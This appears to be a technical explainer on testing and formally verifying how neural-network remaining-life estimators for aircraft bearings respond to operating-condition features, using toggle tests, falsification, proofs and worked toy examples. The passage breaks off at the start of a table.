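# Checking operating-condition properties of machine-learning estimators: simulation tests and formal proofs

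## Estimators that read a time window, and the properties asked of them

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the operating time a component has left before it needs repair or replacement. An estimator here is a trained machine-learning model that takes a window of recent sensor measurements and returns one number, such as the RUL of an aircraft bearing in hours. The window is the block of consecutive time steps, each with several features, that the estimator reads at once.

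Some of those features describe the equipment's operating conditions, such as its load, the phase of flight or the environment, and engineers often know beforehand how the output should respond to them. For example, if a harsher environment wears a bearing faster, changing the environment from mild to harsh, with all else fixed, should not lengthen the predicted life. An operating-condition property is a requirement on how the output may change when such a feature changes. One way to check it is to switch the feature across the whole window, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. Another is to compute a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set, which takes more computation. Both methods require an exact statement of the property and of the inputs for which it should hold.

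### A bearing-life estimator

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, has published an estimator of this kind together with properties for others to verify. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe it as a convolutional neural network that estimates the life of aircraft mechanical components such as bearings. Such a network slides small filters over the window, each computing a weighted sum of neighbouring entries, and then combines the results in fully connected layers. Each weighted sum is followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

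The estimator has become a standard problem in an annual contest for software that proves properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists three versions that differ in number of filters and input size. These versions have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take between 400 and 800 input numbers. A window x with T time steps and F features contains T × F numbers, so 20 steps of 20 features make 400 numbers and 40 steps make 800. The output f(x) is a single number, the predicted remaining life.

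Maintenance staff use that number on the ground to help decide which components to inspect by hand and when to repair or replace one, according to *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) of its joint work with Collins. It may also let them inspect components less often. Ladner and colleagues mention that the estimate could also be used in flight to inform pilots about the health of components.

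Overestimates and underestimates of remaining life are not equally serious. If the estimator reports too many hours, maintenance comes late and the bearing may fail in service. Javanmardi, Aimiyekagbon and colleagues (2024), in *Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation of Bearings Operating under Time-Varying Conditions*, write that bearing failure can lead to expensive downtime, damage to other parts, and catastrophe where the bearing supports critical equipment. If the estimator reports too few hours, the operator replaces a usable bearing and pays for the part and labour early. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), which deals with combat aircraft engines, similarly contrasts severe flight-safety risk with the cost of premature maintenance. The scheduling model in *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (2026) has separate cost terms for intervening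 too late and too early, and the cost of intervening too late can be much larger.

Researchers build this asymmetry into their scores. *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark for engine-life prediction, uses a formula that Saxena and colleagues proposed in 2008, in which lower scores are better. An error of d cycles adds exp(d/10) − 1 to the score if the estimate is too high and exp(d/13) − 1 if it is too low. An overestimate of 20 cycles adds 6.4, while an underestimate of the same size adds 3.7. At 50 cycles, the figures are 147 and 46. An estimator that predicts a longer life when conditions get harsher risks overestimating it when the bearing may be wearing fastest.

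### Wear indicators and operating-condition features

The window's columns are either condition indicators or operating-condition features. A condition indicator measures the part's wear, usually through vibration or temperature. An operating-condition feature describes the conditions the part works under and gives no direct information about the part's state.

In an experiment at Paderborn University, Javanmardi and colleagues ran 17 ball bearings to failure while load and speed changed at random between measurements. They kept wear features separate from the operating condition. For the wear features, they split the vibration spectrum into frequency bands and took the highest amplitude in each. The operating condition was three other numbers: peak dynamic load, mean static load and mean rotating speed. C-MAPSS, a widely used NASA benchmark of simulated aircraft engines, has the same division,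 with 21 sensor readings and three operating settings per flight cycle. Nie, Wang and Su (2026), in *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling*, feed their model 30 cycles at a time, or 720 numbers.

Operating conditions change how fast a part wears. *Degradation-based residual life prediction under different environments* (2014) reports that environmental conditions can significantly speed up or slow the degradation of working components. The bearing type tested at Paderborn has a basic rating life of about five hours under a load of 4.5 kilonewtons at 2,500 revolutions per minute. This is the life that 90% of a batch should reach. In the standard formula for ball bearings, this life falls with the cube of the load, so half the load would give about eight times the life.

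Operating conditions also change the measurements. *Remaining useful life prediction of machinery under time-varying operating conditions* (Li, Gebraeel and colleagues, 2019) separates two effects of a change in speed or load. The part starts to wear at a different rate, and the measured signal jumps at the moment of the change, although the part is no more worn than it was just before. An estimator that treats the jump as wear will raise false alarms.

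Designers handle the operating condition in several ways, and their choice determines whether an operating-condition property is worth checking. Javanmardi and colleagues compared estimators that ignore the condition, estimators that use it only to rescale the vibration features, and estimators that take it as an extra input. If the estimator ignores the condition, switching it changes nothing, so there is nothing to test. If the estimator uses the condition for rescaling, the engineer has to specify whether "all else fixed" refers to the raw vibration or to the rescaled features, because they cannot both stay fixed when the condition changes. A check can directly test how the network has learned to use the condition only if the condition is an ordinary input, as the flight phase, mission and environment can be for an estimator like the one from Collins.

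### Three forms of the property

Let the condition feature be 0 for "mild" and 1 for "severe". For any window x, let S₀x be x with the condition set to "mild" at every time step, and let S₁x be x with it set to "severe" at every step. Both replace the original condition values, so comparing them depends only on the other T × (F − 1) entries of x, which is 380 numbers for a window of 20 steps and 20 features.

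The ordered form is

f(S₁x) ≤ f(S₀x) − m, with a margin m ≥ 0.

With m = 0, the property only rules out a longer prediction under severe conditions than under mild ones, so an estimator that ignores the condition column satisfies it. A positive margin requires the prediction under severe conditions to be at least m hours shorter, but an engineer cannot choose m freely. Near the end of life, the prediction under mild conditions may be three hours, and a margin of five would then require a negative prediction under severe conditions. A positive margin also fails at the top of the scale if the training target is capped. Nie and colleagues follow the common practice of capping it at 125 cycles, and an estimator that has learned this cap correctly returns 125 for a healthy engine in either condition. A positive margin therefore makes sense only on windows away from both ends of the scale.

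The invariant form is

|f(S₁x) − f(S₀x)| ≤ ε.

Invariance suits a feature that should make no practical difference. For example, if a part's future flights are the same, its remaining hours do not depend on whether the sensors recorded the window during climb or cruise. The engine model by Nie and colleagues comes close to this idea. It splits its internal state into a degradation component and a condition component, computes the remaining life from the degradation component alone, and adds a training penalty for correlation between that component and the operating settings. The penalty encourages invariance but does not guarantee it, and the settings still enter the step that updates the degradation component. The value of ε for such a model must therefore still be measured or proved.

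The range form requires a ≤ f(x) ≤ b whenever the condition is severe and the other features lie in stated ranges. In an invented example, a bearing under severe conditions, with every vibration feature in the top fifth of its range, must have a predicted life between 0 and 50 hours. The Collins benchmark includes properties of this form, named "if-then". They concern one run of the network at a time, whereas the ordered and invariant forms compare two runs on related inputs. Computer scientists call a two-run property a hyperproperty, or more exactly a 2-safety property, and it needs a special encoding before a proof tool can handle it.

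These forms are not interchangeable. An invariant property with ε = 5 allows the prediction to rise by five hours under severe conditions, which the ordered form forbids. Range properties imply the ordered form only when their intervals do not overlap, such as 100 to 200 hours for mild conditions and 0 to 100 for severe. No estimator can satisfy both the invariant form and an ordered form whose margin exceeds ε, so an engineer must decide which one the physics supports.

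That is less obvious than it looks, because of the jump that Li and colleagues describe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vibration index is the sum of wear and a contribution from the load, and that the bearing fails when wear reaches 10. If the index reads 6, wear is 5 under mild load, which contributes 1, but only 3 under severe load, which contributes 3. If wear grows by 0.05 an hour in mild conditions and 0.10 in severe ones, the bearing has 100 hours left under mild load and 70 under severe load, as the ordered form requires. But if severe conditions raise the rate only to 0.06, the correct answers are 100 and 117 hours, so an estimator that got both right would violate the property.

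So the ordered form is right when the faster wear outweighs the correction for the louder signal, or when someone has already corrected the wear features so that they no longer depend on load. Neither a test nor a proof can establish this. The engineer has to argue it from knowledge of bearings before writing the property down.

### Stability, monotonicity and accuracy

Three other requirements on life estimators resemble the operating-condition property, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for it.

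Stability means that small input noise changes the output only slightly. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, study it for networks that read time series, where noise may be accidental or deliberate. The Collins benchmark has a version, called robustness, in which between 2 and 16 entries of the window vary by 5% to 40%. Cofer (2023), a Collins researcher, in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses "stability" for disturbances around training points and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the conditions the system is designed for. Regulators have their own definitions. Switching the operating condition moves a whole column from one end of its scale to the other, so it is not noise in either sense. An estimator that responds smoothly to the sensors but adds ten hours whenever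 the condition column is "severe" is stable against sensor noise, yet it breaks the ordered form on every window.

Monotonicity in a wear indicator means that more measured wear never gives a longer predicted life. This property has a strong physical basis, since Milani, Zappalá and Watson describe bearing degradation as a highly monotonic process, the result of irreversible changes that start at the microscopic scale and spread until failure. Load, by contrast, can rise and fall over time. The ordered form has the same mathematical shape as monotonicity but applies to a different column, so a network can satisfy one and violate the other.

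"Monotonicity" also has more than one meaning. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) in one case uses it for the sequence of values that a condition indicator takes within the window, rather than for how the predicted life depends on that indicator. Elsewhere it refers to the curve of successive predictions, which should fall as a component ages. Readers who see that an estimator's monotonicity has been verified therefore need to check which variable it is monotonic in.

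Accuracy compares predictions with the lives that components really had. It can conflict with the other requirements. In *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024), a training penalty that favored monotonic prediction curves raised a monotonicity measure from 0.60 to 0.79, but also raised the typical error from 51.1 to 54.7, or by about 7%. A more basic problem is that a bearing fails only once, under the conditions it happened to meet, so no dataset contains the true remaining life for both S₀x and S₁x. At least one of the two outputs in every comparison therefore has no recorded life to be scored against.

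### For all windows in which set?

Stated in full, the ordered form is f(S₁x) ≤ f(S₀x) − m for all x in D, where D is the declared domain, the set of inputs for which the property is claimed to hold. Most of the difficulty in checking the property comes from having to cover every input in D.

A toy estimator makes this visible. Let its output depend only on the mean vibration v over the window and on the condition c, by the formula

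f = 200 − 10v − 30c + 4cv hours.

Switching from mild to severe changes the output by 4v − 30 hours, so with m = 0 the ordered form holds exactly when v is at most 7.5. Whether the estimator satisfies the property therefore depends on D, for which there are four natural candidates.

D may be the set of recorded test windows. If vibration never exceeded 6 in the recordings, the property holds on all of them. The set is finite, so an engineer can check every window, but it covers only the past behavior of a limited number of bearings.

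D may consist of small boxes around the recorded windows, where each entry can move by a stated amount. In the toy example, a tolerance of 1 on the vibration lets v reach 7, and the property still holds. The stability and monotonicity properties in the Collins benchmark are local in this way: a script picks points at random from a test dataset and builds a property around each. Kirov and colleagues replaced a global property with a representative set of local ones at the test points because existing tools handle local properties efficiently. They leave it to future work to gather evidence that this replacement is justified and to derive bounds on the approximation. The boxes also vary in fewer dimensions than the size of the network suggests. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives the Collins problems between 2 and 200 effective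 input dimensions, apparently counting only the entries that a property allows to vary.

D may be the whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work. In the simplest case, the ODD is a minimum and a maximum for every feature. If it allows vibration from 0 to 10, the toy estimator fails, because at v = 8 it predicts 120 hours in mild conditions and 122 in severe ones. This domain includes the inputs that Cofer discusses under generalization, which lie inside the ODD but between the training points. Even if each of 380 entries could take only its lowest or highest value, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ windows. Cofer lists dense coverage of the ODD by testing as an option for some low-complexity systems, but a time window with hundreds of entries has far too many possible values for that.

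Most of those windows could never occur, such as one in which the vibration jumps between its minimum and maximum at every time step, or one in which a worn bearing repairs itself. So D may instead be the set of physically possible windows. If mechanics always withdraw a bearing before its vibration reaches 7.2, the toy estimator satisfies the property on every window that can arise in service, and the failure at v = 8 has no practical consequence. Safety depends on the set of possible windows, but nobody has an exact description of it. Cofer describes real-world inputs as concentrated on a lower-dimensional manifold, a thin curved surface inside the space of all conceivable inputs, and proposes to compute that surface and test along it. Another approach is to add explicit constraints to the ODD, such as a limit on how fast a temperature can change between steps. Each constraint removes impossible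 windows, but a mistaken one also removes possible windows, and a real failure in those could then go unnoticed.

A proof over one set covers every set inside it, so a proof over the whole ODD would also cover the possible windows. A violation found in a small set is still a violation in any larger set that contains it. But a proof over small boxes doesn't cover the space between them, and a violation found somewhere in the ODD may occur at a window that no bearing could produce.

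### Testing, falsification and proof

Testing means running the estimator on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the property. For the ordered and invariant forms, each test takes two runs. The best-known version is the toggle test, which takes a window, sets the condition feature to one value at every step and then to the other, and compares the two outputs. A passed test shows that the property holds for that window only. If D is a finite list and the engineer tests every member, the property is established on D and a proof tool would add nothing. If D also contains untested windows, the tests don't show whether the property holds for them.

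Falsification searches for a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the property. For the ordered form, the search tries to maximize g(x) = f(S₁x) − f(S₀x) + m, since any window where g is positive is a violation. A common method, projected gradient descent, starts from a window in D, takes a small step in the direction that increases g fastest, moves back into D if the step has left it, and repeats. It is usually run from many starting points. In the toy example, every step raises v, and the search soon passes 7.5. With a real network, g has local maxima where the search can get stuck. The 2026 competition included synthetic networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden where projected gradient descent struggles to find them. A counterexample is conclusive because anyone can run the network on it and confirm the violation, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the property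 holds.

Formal verification computes a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input in D, or else finds a counterexample. A tool calculates a limit that g cannot exceed anywhere in D, rather than trying windows one at a time. If that limit is zero or less, the property holds throughout D. If it is positive, the property may be false, or the calculation may be too coarse. For example, the property is true for the toy estimator with v between 0 and 6. The prediction is at most 170 hours under severe conditions and at least 140 under mild conditions, so a tool that bounds the two runs separately gets a limit of 30 for g, which is inconclusive. But if the tool cuts the range of v at 3, 4.5 and 5.25 and repeats the calculation on each of the four pieces, every limit is zero or less, which proves the property.

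A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Completeness usually comes from repeated splitting, as in the toy example; the 2022 competition report describes a tool called VeriNet that becomes complete through a refinement of this kind, known as branch and bound. In practice, splitting can produce too many pieces to check in the time allowed, and a complete method that reaches its time limit also has to answer "unknown". In the competition's scoring, Ladner and colleagues awarded ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or an unknown, and they deducted 150 points for a wrong answer.

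## How the toggle test works and when it settles the question

The toggle test needs only a trained estimator, a collection of windows and the margin m from the ordered form. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. For most declared domains it tests only a sample of the windows, but for some estimators and claims its result applies to the whole domain.

### The procedure

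For the ordered form, the test has five steps:

1. Choose a set W of windows from the declared domain.
2. For each window x in W, make two copies. Write the "mild" value into the condition column of one copy at every time step and the "severe" value into the other. Leave all other entries as they are.
3. Run the estimator on both copies and record the difference d(x) = f(S₁x) − f(S₀x).
4. Compare the difference with the margin. The window passes if d(x) ≤ −m.
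5. Report the largest d(x) in W, with the window that produced it.

For the invariant form, the window passes if |d(x)| ≤ ε, and the engineer reports the largest |d(x)|.

The last step uses the worst case because the mean can hide a violation. The toy estimator from the previous section, f = 200 − 10v − 30c + 4cv, has the difference d = 4v − 30. On four windows with mean vibration 1, 2, 3 and 8, the differences are −26, −22, −18 and +2 hours. The fourth window violates the property even though the mean difference is −16 hours, well within the passing range.

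The mean also depends on the mix of windows. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. In a toggle test, adding many easy windows lowers the mean but cannot lower the maximum.

The ordered form is a claim about every window in D, so one violation refutes it, however rare violations are. Wiesbrock argues that a single wrong answer does not show a learned system to be defective, because such systems always make some errors. That is reasonable for an accuracy requirement, which allows a certain error rate, but not for the ordered form.

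Many estimators rescale their inputs before the network reads them, which can spoil the comparison. MathWorks' MATLAB example *Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Monotonic Neural Networks* shifts and scales every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 20% of the training data came from severe conditions, this changes "mild" from 0 to −0.5 and "severe" from 1 to 2. An engineer who writes 0 and 1 into the rescaled column is then comparing values equivalent to 0.2 and 0.6 on the original scale, neither of which is a real condition.

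The same example discards features that stay constant or vary too little, so the engineer should also check that the condition column still reaches the network. If the column has been discarded, every difference is zero and the estimator trivially passes the ordered form with m = 0.

The two runs must also differ only in the condition. The ordinary convolutional network in the MathWorks example uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off half the units in a layer. If dropout stays on during the test, two runs on the same input give different outputs. An estimator that carries memory from one window to the next needs a reset before each run. The engine model in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) avoids both problems because it has no memory or randomness, and its output for each flight cycle depends only on 13 numbers. For other models,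 a simple precaution is to run one copy twice on the same input and confirm that the outputs are identical.

The test needs two runs per window. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, measured average times of 20 and 46 microseconds per input for two systems of small collision-avoidance networks on a workstation processor. A convolutional life estimator may be slower, but even at a millisecond per run, testing 10,000 windows takes 20 seconds. A condition with k levels needs k runs per window. If the levels are ordered by severity, comparing each level with the next is enough for m = 0.

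### Why the test needs no true remaining life

An ordinary software test compares the output with a correct answer from a source called an oracle. A toggle test has no oracle, because no bearing has a recorded life under both conditions. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) classes supervised machine-learning models in general as "non-testable" programs, meaning that nobody can define a complete and correct oracle for them.

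Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking a relation between outputs. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998, according to *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021), which describes it as one of the most popular ways to test machine-learning applications. A metamorphic relation for a program P has the form

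for all x and y: rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y)).

Here rᵢ is a relation between two inputs, and rₒ is a relation that their outputs must satisfy whenever rᵢ holds. In the toggle test, rᵢ requires windows x and y to match except in the condition column, which is "mild" throughout x and "severe" throughout y, and rₒ is P(y) ≤ P(x) − m. The original input is usually called the "source test case" and the input derived from it the "follow-up test case", as in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022). In the toggle test, these are S₀x and S₁x.

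A violation shows a minimum size for the estimator's error even when the true life is unknown. Suppose the estimator predicts 140 hours under mild conditions and 152 under severe ones, and the true life under severe conditions does not exceed the true life under mild ones. Then the estimator has overestimated the severe case, underestimated the mild case, or both, and the two errors add up to at least 12 hours. At least one prediction is therefore wrong by 6 hours or more, although the test does not show which one.

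This reasoning depends on the relation being true of real bearings. *Discovering Boundary Values* identifies defining suitable relations as the main difficulty of metamorphic testing. This is difficult for the toggle test because, as described in the previous section, severe conditions can raise the vibration signal as well as the rate of wear.

A pass is much weaker evidence about accuracy. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* points out that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a useless estimator that returns 100 hours for every window satisfies the ordered form with m = 0.

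*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at Accenture, a consulting company, on an application that predicts computer outages from past measurements such as memory allocation. Part of the application is an LSTM, a network that reads a time series step by step, which makes it similar to a life estimator. The researchers wrote 19 metamorphic relations and found eight previously unknown issues in the application, which was already in use. They then planted artificial bugs in a reference version of the forecaster, and the relations caught 65.9% of them. The toggle test checks only one relation, so it should not replace tests of accuracy. It also doesn't measure how often violations will occur in service, since, as Wiesbrock notes, metamorphic testing adds test cases without taking the statistical nature of the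 system into account.

Collins Aerospace and EASA tested other properties in ForMuLA, whose report came out in April 2023. EASA describes demonstrations of data quality assessment, stability, robustness and the verification of intended behavior. Cofer lists the verified properties as stability, robustness and monotonicity. Neither description mentions switching an operating condition.

The related paper *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* combines simulation-based falsification with abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on the output for a whole set of inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the monotonicity properties in the competition version of the Collins benchmark cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point, not a full switch from one value to the other.

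### Claims about a finite list of windows

The simplest case is a finite list of windows that the engineer runs in full. For example, an airline may have 40,000 recorded windows and want to know whether a new version of its estimator violates the ordered form on any of them. The check takes 80,000 runs, or 80 seconds at a millisecond each. Because the runs use the actual program, the result also covers rounding and programming errors that a mathematical model of the network might leave out. The result does not cover windows recorded later.

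An operator can run the test on each new window as it arrives. The claim then concerns only that window, so two runs settle it. If a bearing has worked under severe conditions throughout the window and the test finds a violation, the software can return the smaller of the two predictions. With this rule, the prediction under severe conditions can never exceed the one under mild conditions, whatever the network has learned. Every prediction requires a second run, however, and the rule does not make the mild prediction accurate. If the mild prediction is too low, the rule carries that error over to the severe case.

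### Inputs coarse enough to enumerate

If every input can take only a few values, the declared domain is a finite list, and an engineer may be able to run the network on all of it. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, did this for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn left or right, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, a family of systems that take their advice from precomputed tables. Even a reduced ACAS X table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space.

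HCAS has 40 networks. Each takes the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it and its relative heading. With 32 distances and 41 values for each angle, each network has 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 possible inputs. VCAS has nine networks, each with four input variables and 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 possible inputs. The totals are about 2.2 million inputs for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS.

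Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on all these inputs, then compared each network's advice for every one of its inputs with the original table. They stored each input the network got wrong, with the correct advice, in a small lookup table. The finished system, called a safety net, checks this lookup table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. On average, the networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of inputs in HCAS and 97.77% in VCAS, so the lookup tables need roughly 7,500 and 810,000 entries. The complete systems take up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB, respectively.

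The finished system gives the correct advice for every listed input, even if the networks are poor, because a worse network only makes the lookup table longer. When the training data contain every possible input, a model cannot overfit in the usual sense of memorising its training data and failing on new inputs. Checking all 36.5 million inputs takes less than half an hour at the measured speed of 46 microseconds per input, whereas training the VCAS networks took about 269 hours.

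The guarantee holds only for the listed inputs. A real aircraft can be at any distance, so the software replaces each live measurement with the nearest listed value before it consults the lookup table or the network. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring table entries instead. Damour and colleagues (2021) came closer to covering continuous inputs with an earlier safety net. They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools to check that the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. If the tools could not confirm this for a box, they added that box to the lookup table.

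Enumeration was possible here partly because HCAS and VCAS are simple. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, which removes two inputs. Designers divide ACAS Xu, a full-scale system for unmanned aircraft, into parts, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part would have about 1.2 billion states. A computer that takes 20 microseconds per state could still check one part in about seven hours, although the full system would probably need larger and slower networks.

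The same approach can check an operating-condition property. The collision-avoidance networks were checked against their original tables. A life estimator has no such table, but the engineer can run the toggle test on every listed input and store a corrected prediction wherever it fails. Suppose an estimator takes load at 5 levels, vibration at 20 and temperature at 20. A single time step then requires 2,000 toggle tests, a window of three steps requires 8 billion, and a window of 20 steps requires about 10⁶⁶. The fuzzy-tree engine model takes only 13 numbers, but at ten levels each they have 10¹³ combinations, which would take more than six years to run at 20 microseconds each. Its 333 rules are easier to enumerate than its inputs because each rule covers a range of inputs.

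Cofer mentions a more drastic form of rounding for some simple systems, in which the software replaces each live input with the nearest training input. The number of toggle tests then equals the number of training inputs, regardless of how many entries each input has. But for a window of 400 entries, the nearest training window may be quite different from the live one, so the prediction may be inaccurate even though the property holds.

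### Estimators whose structure fixes the difference

Sometimes the structure of the estimator guarantees that the difference is the same for every window. Suppose the estimator has the form

f(x) = h(r) + k(c),

where c is the condition column and r is everything else in the window. The difference between the two runs is then k(1, …, 1) − k(0, …, 0), because h(r) appears in both and cancels. One pair of runs on any window gives the difference for all of them. Without its last term, the toy estimator would be f = 200 − 10v − 30c, and severe conditions would shorten every prediction by exactly 30 hours. The term 4cv removes this guarantee, because it makes the effect of the condition depend on the vibration.

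A network has the additive form if the condition column enters only at the final weighted sum, after the last ReLU. In an ordinary convolutional network, it enters with the sensor values at the first layer, and each ReLU can make the condition's effect depend on those values. For example, switching c from 0 to 1 changes the output of the unit max(0, v − 5c) by −2 when v is 2 and by −5 when v is 8.

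The engineer has to establish additivity from the design, because test results cannot prove it. If the vibration were 3 in every recorded window, the original toy estimator would give a difference of −18 hours each time and look additive, but at a vibration of 8 the difference is +2 hours.

A limit on the output weakens the conclusion because it can shrink the difference between the two predictions, though it cannot reverse their order. For example, many estimators replace negative predictions with zero. If the additive version predicts 20 hours under mild conditions, it then predicts 0 under severe ones instead of −10, so the difference is −20 hours instead of −30. The sign is still right, but the estimator would fail a test that required a margin of 30 hours.

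Multiplicative estimators are almost as convenient. If f(x) = h(r) × k(c), where h(r) is never negative and k is always positive, one pair of runs with nonzero outputs gives the ratio of severe to mild predictions everywhere. A ratio of 0.7 proves the ordered form with m = 0 on every window. It does not prove a fixed margin in hours, because a 30% reduction in a short predicted life may be only a few minutes.

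### Estimators that are monotone by construction

A designer can also build an estimator so that its prediction never rises when the condition feature does, even though the size of the effect varies. The MathWorks example uses a general method that starts with a network g whose output cannot change faster than a known rate λ in any input (Lipschitz continuity). It then adds λ times each input for which the output should rise. The slope of g in such an input is at least −λ, so the slope of the sum is at least zero.

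For the ordered form, the sign is the other way round:

f(x) = g(x) − λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T),

where c₁ to c_T are the entries of the condition column. The slope in each of these entries now lies between −2λ and 0. Changing all of them from "mild" to "severe" can therefore shorten the prediction by up to 2λT hours but never lengthen it. With λ = 0.5 and 20 time steps, the reduction is between 0 and 20 hours on every possible window. This proves the ordered form with m = 0 before anyone runs a test. The toggle test is still useful for finding programming mistakes, such as a wrong sign, and for measuring how large the reduction is on particular windows.

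The toggle test is also more informative if the output never rises when an entry in the condition column increases. Every mixed pattern then gives a prediction between f(S₁x) and f(S₀x). In an ordinary network, the two runs do not limit what happens when conditions change partway through the window. With this property, two runs on a window of 20 steps set limits for all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of mild and severe steps. If the two outputs differ by at most ε, switching patterns changes the prediction by at most ε. These limits apply only to the sensor values in that window.

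The guarantee covers the direction the designer chose, even if it is wrong. MathWorks applied the method to simulated aircraft engines and wanted predictions that fall over time. For each sensor, its script compared every engine's first and last readings and set the direction to "increasing" if more than half the engines showed a rise. The script then fitted each sensor's readings with a curve that can move only in that direction, and trained the final network on these curves. MathWorks removed one signal because it had large jumps that no such curve could follow.

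A drawback of this design is that the fitted curves depend only on a sensor's first value and the elapsed time, so an engine that suddenly began to wear faster would keep the same curves. In MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning*, the monotone network is more accurate than an ordinary convolutional network for one test engine, which is too little evidence to show that the constraint improves accuracy in general. A designer who wants only the ordered form can apply the constraint to the condition column and leave the sensor readings as they are, although the limit on the slopes of g still restricts how strongly the prediction can respond to those readings.

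Guarantees for other designs also have conditions. The fuzzy-tree engine model is guaranteed to be monotone only if it computes its output through cumulative sums. A developer who replaced that step would need new tests or a new proof to show whether the model was still monotone.

### Proving the property with a grid of tests

For other estimators, toggle tests can still prove the property on a continuous domain if the difference cannot change much between them. Write d(r) for the difference between the severe and mild predictions when the other entries of the window are r. The argument needs two facts:

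- d changes by at most L hours per unit of input, where the distance between two windows is the largest change in any single entry.
- Every r in the declared domain lies within a distance δ of some tested point r′.

Then d(r) ≤ d(r′) + Lδ. So if d(r′) ≤ −m − Lδ at every tested point, d(r) ≤ −m everywhere. The extra margin of Lδ covers the most that d could increase between tested points.

Suppose L is 40 hours per unit and δ is 0.05. The extra margin is then 40 × 0.05 = 2 hours. If the prediction under severe conditions is at least 2 hours shorter at every tested point, the ordered form with m = 0 also holds at every point in between. With a single free input on a scale from 0 to 1, ten tests at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 are enough. If the smallest observed reduction is only 1 hour, the engineer has to halve δ to 0.025 and run 20 tests.

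No grid is fine enough if the reduction is zero somewhere, as it can be at both ends of the output scale. The engineer must treat these regions separately, for example by applying the grid to the prediction before the software clips it to the output scale.

The proof also requires L to be a true upper limit. The steepest change seen in the tests may be too low, because a steeper one may lie between the tested points. A valid limit can be found by bounding how much each layer of the network can amplify a change and multiplying the bounds, but the product is often far too high. Four layers that each amplify a change by at most 3 give a limit of 81, even if no input reaches it. The difference involves two runs of the network, so its limit can be twice the network's. Cofer lists a related technique that analyses the network's slopes to find an upper bound on its output between training points.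 The network g in the MathWorks construction has a known limit by design, so for an estimator of that kind, a grid could prove a positive margin beyond the m = 0 that the construction already guarantees.

The number of toggle tests grows exponentially with the number of free inputs. With ten points per input, three free inputs need 1,000 tests and eight need 100 million. At 46 microseconds per run, testing eight inputs takes about two and a half hours, and testing ten would take more than ten days.

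A window with 30 time steps and 20 features besides the condition has 600 free entries. Even with only two points per entry, a grid needs 2⁶⁰⁰ tests, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. That grid would also be very coarse: with points at 0.25 and 0.75 on each scale, δ is 0.25, so an L of 40 would require a margin of 10 hours at every test. L would probably be much larger, because all 600 entries can change at once. If each entry alone could change the difference by 40 hours per unit, L could be as high as 24,000.

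The method is therefore practical only when few inputs vary. With ten grid points per dimension, the smallest problems in the Collins benchmark, which have two effective input dimensions, would need about 100 tests, and the largest, which have 200 dimensions, would need 10²⁰⁰. The method can also be practical for an estimator that first reduces its window to a few summary numbers, such as mean vibration and peak temperature, provided that the grid covers every combination of those numbers that a window in the declared domain can produce.

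## Failures the toggle test misses

A toggle test uses sensor readings from recorded windows, holds the condition constant across each window, tries only the condition's two end values, and leaves all other features unchanged. An estimator can pass the test and still respond wrongly to inputs that violate any of these restrictions.

### Between recorded windows

Suppose an estimator uses only the mean vibration v, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the condition c, which is 0 for mild and 1 for severe:

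f(v, c) = 100 − 60v − 10c + 40 · max(0, c + v − 1.5) hours.

Most of this formula is sensible. More vibration shortens the predicted life, and severe conditions take off another 10 hours. The last term is a single ReLU unit. Under mild conditions it is always zero, because v cannot reach 1.5. Under severe conditions it becomes positive once v exceeds 0.5, and from there it adds 40 hours per unit of vibration. The difference between the two runs of a toggle test is therefore

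d(v) = −10 + 40 · max(0, v − 0.5).

| Vibration v | Mild prediction (hours) | Severe prediction (hours) | Difference d (hours) |
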